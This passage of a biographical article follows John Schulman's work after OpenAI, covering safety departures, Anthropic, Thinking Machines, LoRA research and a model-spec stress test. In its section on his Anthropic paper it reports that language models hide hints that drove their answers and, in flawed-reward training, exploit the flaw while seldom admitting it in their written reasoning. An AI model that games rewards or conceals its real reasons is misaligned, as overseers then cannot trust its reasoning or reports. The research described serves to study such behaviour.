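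None of the three ran a safety team, so discontent at OpenAI, if that is why they left, was not confined to safety researchers. Hashim wrote in Transformer that nobody really knew why they had gone. He cited reports of burnout, "turf wars" between executives, and unrest over rushed safety testing. These problems could easily overlap. Meyer noted that Murati often had to settle arguments between cautious researchers and the commercial side, and an executive who grew tired of such arguments could accurately give either conflict or safety as the reason for leaving. The same could be true of Schulman, if the Journal's account of his frustration is accurate.

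In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz with more evidence about OpenAI's treatment of safety. They drew on memos that Sutskever and Dario Amodei had compiled at the company, which they described as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026). According to Tech Brew's summary, the Superalignment team received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware, instead of the promised 20%. Altman told the reporters that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff".

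The investigation makes it considerably more convincing that the people who worked under Sutskever and Leike left as part of a safety exodus. But we can't infer from a figure for their team's computing power how much Schulman's own researchers received that summer.

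## What did Schulman do at Anthropic and afterwards?

Schulman spent about half a year at Anthropic, then joined a start-up founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. He is chief scientist of the company, which was later named Thinking Machines Lab. He had told his OpenAI colleagues that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and do technical work himself. Since then, there has been clearer evidence of his technical work than of a concentration on alignment.

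### His work at Anthropic

Little is publicly known about Schulman's role at Anthropic. The best evidence of what he worked on is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a paper by Chen, Benton and colleagues that Anthropic's alignment science team released in April 2025, about two months after he left. Schulman is sixth of the 15 authors. Leike, with whom he had been pleased to reunite, is also an author, so the two did share some work, but the author list doesn't show what either man contributed.

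The paper is about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read that reasoning to catch a model doing something wrong, but this works only if the reasoning shows what influenced the answer. To test whether it does, the researchers asked models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched its answer to A when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

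Across six kinds of hint, the models usually did not mention using the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. In a second experiment, the team trained models in settings whose reward was deliberately flawed, so a model could score well by following a planted hint to a wrong answer. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

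Both models are old now, and an influence is fairly easy to hide in multiple-choice questions, since a model can answer many of them without writing anything down. A task that needs long written working might expose more. Still, the result complicates Schulman's 2023 paper on mathematics, which suggested that rewarding each step of a solution would leave a model less to gain from bad reasoning. That is less reassuring if a model can write plausible steps and take its answer from somewhere else.

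### Leaving after half a year

Anthropic confirmed on 5 February 2025 that Schulman had left. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said the company was sad to see him leave but fully supported his decision, according to Reuters' *John Schulman leaves AI startup Anthropic* (2025). Schulman then wrote on X that he had left the week before. The American Bazaar quotes the post, in which he said that leaving "wasn't easy" and promised more details of his new opportunity in the coming weeks.

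Schulman left Anthropic to join Mira Murati's start-up. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI cofounder John Schulman is joining Mira Murati’s startup after brief stint*, attributed this to two anonymous people who had heard it directly from those involved. The start-up had not yet announced a name or a clear product, and Goldman could not establish what Schulman would do there. He did not answer her email, and no fuller explanation for his departure seems to have emerged since.

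Schulman left Anthropic within six months, although he had gone there to work with people who cared about the same problems and, by his own account, found good colleagues and a stimulating place to work. There is no sign of a quarrel, though one is possible, and he published with Anthropic researchers later that year. The new job may be enough to explain the move. Anthropic already had its founders and an established research agenda, whereas at a new company Schulman could help choose the agenda, as he had at OpenAI in 2015. He also knew Murati well from OpenAI.

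In its statement of aims, Thinking Machines promised AI that more people could understand and adapt to their own needs. It intended to build models "at the frontier of capabilities", and it expected research and products to improve each other, much as they had in Schulman's years at OpenAI. Alignment was part of the plan but not its main focus. The company said it would prevent misuse of its models, share methods for building safe systems, and help outside alignment researchers by releasing code, datasets and model specifications, the documents that set out how a model should behave.

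### Cheaper ways to customize a model

Schulman's most prominent work at Thinking Machines is *LoRA Without Regret*, a technical study of post-training. It was published in September 2025 on the company's research blog, *Connectionism*, and is credited to "John Schulman in collaboration with others". Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, normally adjusts every parameter and usually takes about ten times as many chips as running the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which other researchers introduced in 2021, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. Before Schulman's study, it was unclear how much this reduced the quality of the result.

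A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA replaces each matrix *W* with

$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where γ is a fixed scaling factor and *B* and *A* are two thin matrices, the only parts that training changes. Their width is called the rank. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds nearly 17 million numbers, but a LoRA of rank 1 for that matrix needs only 8,192. The cost is that the add-on can make only fairly simple changes to the original.

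Schulman and his colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRAs of ranks from 1 to 512 on open Llama and Qwen models. They tried a range of learning rates (how far each step moves the parameters) for every setting, because LoRA works best at a rate about ten times higher than ordinary fine-tuning does, and the wrong rate can make it look worse than it is. With suitable learning rates and LoRA applied to all the model's layers, the two methods learned equally well from small and medium-sized datasets. LoRA did worse when the data exceeded what the add-on could store, and sometimes when the model learned from very large batches.

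In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 LoRA was enough. The training objective was close to the *rA* term in Schulman's own PPO, without the clipping. The team's explanation was that reinforcement learning gives a model little information to store. A model can learn something from every token when it imitates a written answer, but when it receives only a score at the end, it learns perhaps one bit from each attempt. In one experiment the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems, which gave it roughly 320,000 bits to store in the rank-1 LoRA's three million parameters.

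All the reinforcement learning experiments used mathematics problems whose answers a computer could check, so they don't establish that a tiny add-on can learn everything people want from an assistant. The result has still been useful to others. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the work with the company's free training software, puts the computing required at about 67% of what ordinary fine-tuning needs.

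This is the kind of hands-on research that Schulman said he had missed. At one point the early learning curves for different ranks were so similar that the team worried a bug was making the program ignore the rank. A December 2025 interview also suggests that he was working on details himself. According to a summary by daily.dev, he described using coding assistants, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and using GPT-5 Pro to search the literature and develop ideas.

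In the interview, he also introduced Tinker, the company's first product, which lets researchers fine-tune large language models without managing the chips. *Fine-Tuning Simplified* explains that the customer writes the training algorithm and the software spreads the work over many processors. LoRA suits Tinker because many customers' add-ons can share one copy of a model. Mantic, a forecasting company, has used Tinker since the launch to train models to predict world events, as Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison describe in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*.

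Tinker could help alignment researchers run post-training experiments that once required a job at a large laboratory, but it can just as easily help someone build a better sales assistant. It therefore counts as alignment work only loosely, although it follows directly from Schulman's speciality before he became head of alignment science.

### A study of conflicting rules

Schulman's clearest contribution to alignment since leaving Anthropic is a paper from October 2025. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) looked for cases where the written rules for a model contradict each other or don't cover the situation. Schulman is the fourth of five authors and is listed under Thinking Machines Lab. Two of the others were at Anthropic, and the lead author was in its fellows programme. The study tested several models released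 after Schulman left Anthropic, so his authorship doesn't just reflect work he had finished there.

The team began with a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had language models write requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one request, an imaginary user who has to address a board in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. An assistant can't fully follow that instruction and also give sound business advice.

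Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered the requests. Another model scored every answer on each of the two values, from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it), and the team measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. They counted a request as divisive if the spread reached about 1.5, as it would if six answers scored 1 and six scored 4. More than 70,000 requests met this threshold.

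The researchers suspected that models disagree most where the rules give them the least guidance. They tested this on OpenAI's model specification, the only detailed one public at the time, by having three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. All five broke the rules in 9.7% of the cases where they had disagreed most, but in only 0.7% of those where they had largely agreed. If five models give quite different answers and none is acceptable, the rules may be impossible to follow. For example, OpenAI's specification required models to assume that users had good intentions, but it also restricted risky information. Any answer to a request for such information could therefore be a violation if the user might be an honest researcher.

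The study's weak point is its judging, since any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. The 9.7% figure depends on a majority vote, and it rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough. Zhang and colleagues treat the disagreements as further evidence that the rules are ambiguous, which is plausible given their examples. One judge accepted a homeschooling science plan that left out evolution and climate change because nothing in it was false, while another counted the omission as inaccurate. But some of the disagreement could come from judges' errors. The exact rates are less convincing than the individual contradictions, which anyone can check by reading the rules.

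The study continues work that Schulman started at OpenAI, where he helped train models to follow short, explicit rules about safe replies. This method can make a model follow its rules more closely, but it can't help much if the rules conflict.

### Decentralized alignment

In its July 2026 essay *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, Thinking Machines went further and questioned whether one set of rules should govern a model that everyone uses. The essay is unsigned, so it shows the company's position and only indirectly Schulman's, though as chief scientist he presumably accepts most of it.

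In the essay, the company argues that AI must learn continually from people such as cooks and shopkeepers where they are, because they know things about their work that they could never fully write down. It makes a similar argument about values. Today a few developers decide how AI behaves, and each uses its last model to generate training data and rewards for the next, so the same character passes from model to model and reaches every customer. The company warns that even if a developer means well, a single place that sets everyone's values becomes "a locus of power to be captured".

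As a remedy, it proposes decentralized alignment, in which people and organisations train their own values into a model's weights. It considers prompts inadequate because they change a model's manner but not its deeper habits. A model that instructions could transform completely would also be easy to attack.

This gives a different answer to a question that has recurred in Schulman's career about whose intentions an aligned model should follow. The 2022 RLHF models followed the intentions of a small group of labelers and researchers. By the essay's standards that is a fault, though the company also has a commercial interest in correcting it, since it sells the tools for customizing models.

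Anyone who can train good values into a model can also train bad ones into it. The essay acknowledges this risk and says the company is researching ways to make models safer "without taking away ownership", but it does not explain how that would stop a determined owner. The plan is also hard to combine with the joint pause that Schulman discussed with Patel in May 2024, which he thought possible because there were so few large developers. The more organisations that own and retrain powerful models, the harder such an agreement would be to reach or enforce. Schulman may have changed his mind, or he may think that an agreement among the few companies that train models from scratch would be enough.

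### His view of the pace of progress

Schulman returned to Patel's podcast in September 2026, still as chief scientist of Thinking Machines. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), the host asked three researchers to suppose that superintelligent AI had not transformed the world by 2036, and to name the most likely technical reason.

Schulman said that each new model catches up with people in some areas, but its weaknesses, especially poor judgment and an inability to check itself, remain bottlenecks. A model may write far more code than a person without making an engineer a hundred times more productive. He also described a cycle in which people call a new model AGI and then find that "it starts to feel dumb after a month or so". He thought the cycle might repeat more times than people expect, but found it hard to predict how many.

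Patel had asked for the best case against a rapid takeoff, so Schulman's answer was not a forecast of slow progress. But he was also describing the present, and he evidently did not think AGI had arrived, although the early end of the range he gave Patel in May 2024 had passed.

### Who followed him at OpenAI

It is not clear who, if anyone, inherited Schulman's title of head of alignment science. Johannes Heidecke, who had been at OpenAI since 2021, succeeded Lilian Weng in the neighbouring job of head of safety systems in 2024. His responsibilities overlapped with Schulman's field, as they included model alignment and rule-based rewards, which were the subject of Schulman's last OpenAI paper.

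Heidecke's departure became public in July 2026. Stan (2026) reported it in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, citing Wired. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent head. OpenAI had made a similar choice in May 2024, when it broke up the Superalignment team.
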